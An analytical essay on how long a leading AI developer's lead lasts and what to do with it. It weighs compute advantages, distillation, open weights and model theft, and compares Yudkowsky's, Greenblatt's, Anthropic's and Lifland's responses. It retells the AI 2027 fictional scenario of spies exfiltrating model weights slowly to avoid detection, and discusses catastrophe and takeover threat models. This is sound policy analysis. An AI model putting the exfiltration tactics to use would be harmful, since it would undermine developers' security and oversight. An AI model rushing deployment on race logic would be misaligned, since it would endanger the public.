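Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the advantage will go to whoever has the most chips. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the better models then do more of the research. *AI 2027* predicts that the gap will widen, because in its scenario this process makes AI research 25 times as fast in America and 10 times as fast in China by August 2027. Bottlenecks can limit the effect, however. In the same scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast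 when it runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer.

Past algorithmic advances partly support Anthropic. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less computation than earlier designs to reach the same translation quality. But older designs can be more efficient in small models, so a developer with few chips could test an idea like the transformer and wrongly reject it. Once a leader has published or released the idea, though, the follower no longer has to discover it.

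So far, the trends are ambiguous. scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 25 if Mythos is included. Moonshot was gaining about 14 and Z.ai about 16, while OpenAI was gaining only 14. Anthropic seems to be pulling away, but American companies as a group may not be, and each trend is based on only a few models.

### How a lead can disappear

Distillation can begin as soon as a model is released, and publishing the weights gives others the model itself. If the second developer to reach a dangerous level publishes its weights, Yudkowsky's count of five other actors could rise by hundreds the next day, because the newcomers would need no research of their own. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private, which would make this less likely.

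Theft is the fastest route to an unreleased model. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's newest model about a month after the company begins its final training. They copy about 4% of the parameters from each of some 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid attention, and finish in under two hours. The scenario illustrates why a lead based on one secret file could end overnight. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and maybe the model itself.

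In the scenario, DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace even with the stolen model, mainly because it has fewer chips, and six months later it is two months behind again. Theft would let a follower reach a dangerous level soon after the leader, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, but it wouldn't let the follower keep up afterward.

### What to do about a short lead

People who agree that leads are short disagree about what a leader should do. Yudkowsky's answer is to act before followers catch up. If a careless follower would kill everyone, a leader that waits has gained nothing by being careful. But a deadline doesn't make powerful AI safer to use. Yudkowsky's own *AGI Ruin* argues that developers are not on course to make such a system safe, and that they would have to succeed on the first critical attempt. A leader that misjudged its AI could cause the disaster it was trying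 to prevent, months before a follower could have.

Another response is to use the lead to proceed more cautiously, as in Greenblatt's plan for a company that is two to nine months ahead. This requires no dramatic intervention, and even a few months could be enough to find a serious fault. But it works only if the leader can fix the fault before the lead runs out or persuade others to stop, because otherwise another developer will build the dangerous system instead.

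Anthropic wants to lengthen the American lead. It argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that companies in a close race feel pressure to skip safety measures. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies, but its point about pressure is sound. In AI 2027, executives at the fictional company OpenBrain make their decision under that pressure.

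A longer lead over China wouldn't remove the pressure American companies put on each other. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only 30 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If Anthropic had paused alone in June 2026, OpenAI would probably have overtaken it well before any Chinese company did. Export controls can give American companies as a group more time, but the companies would still need a rule or an agreement to use that time for safety. They could also release more powerful models sooner if they took a longer lead as permission to hurry.

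Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this urgency. They want the whole industry to pause or deliberately slow development, and then an international agreement. A short lead gives both sides a reason to agree, because neither can be confident of winning and each bears the consequences of the other's mistakes. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks the prospects for talks with China are best when America is far ahead. The weaker side may be keener on a treaty, as China is in *AI 2027*, but American officials in that story show little interest because they expect to win.

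Yudkowsky objects that agreements to hold back only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops everywhere. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, because algorithms are easy to hide and keep needing less computing power, but it matters less for an agreement meant only to gain a few years. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and few companies are close enough to the frontier to need watching. An agreement that slowed those companies for three years would provide more time for safety work than any lead measured since 2023.
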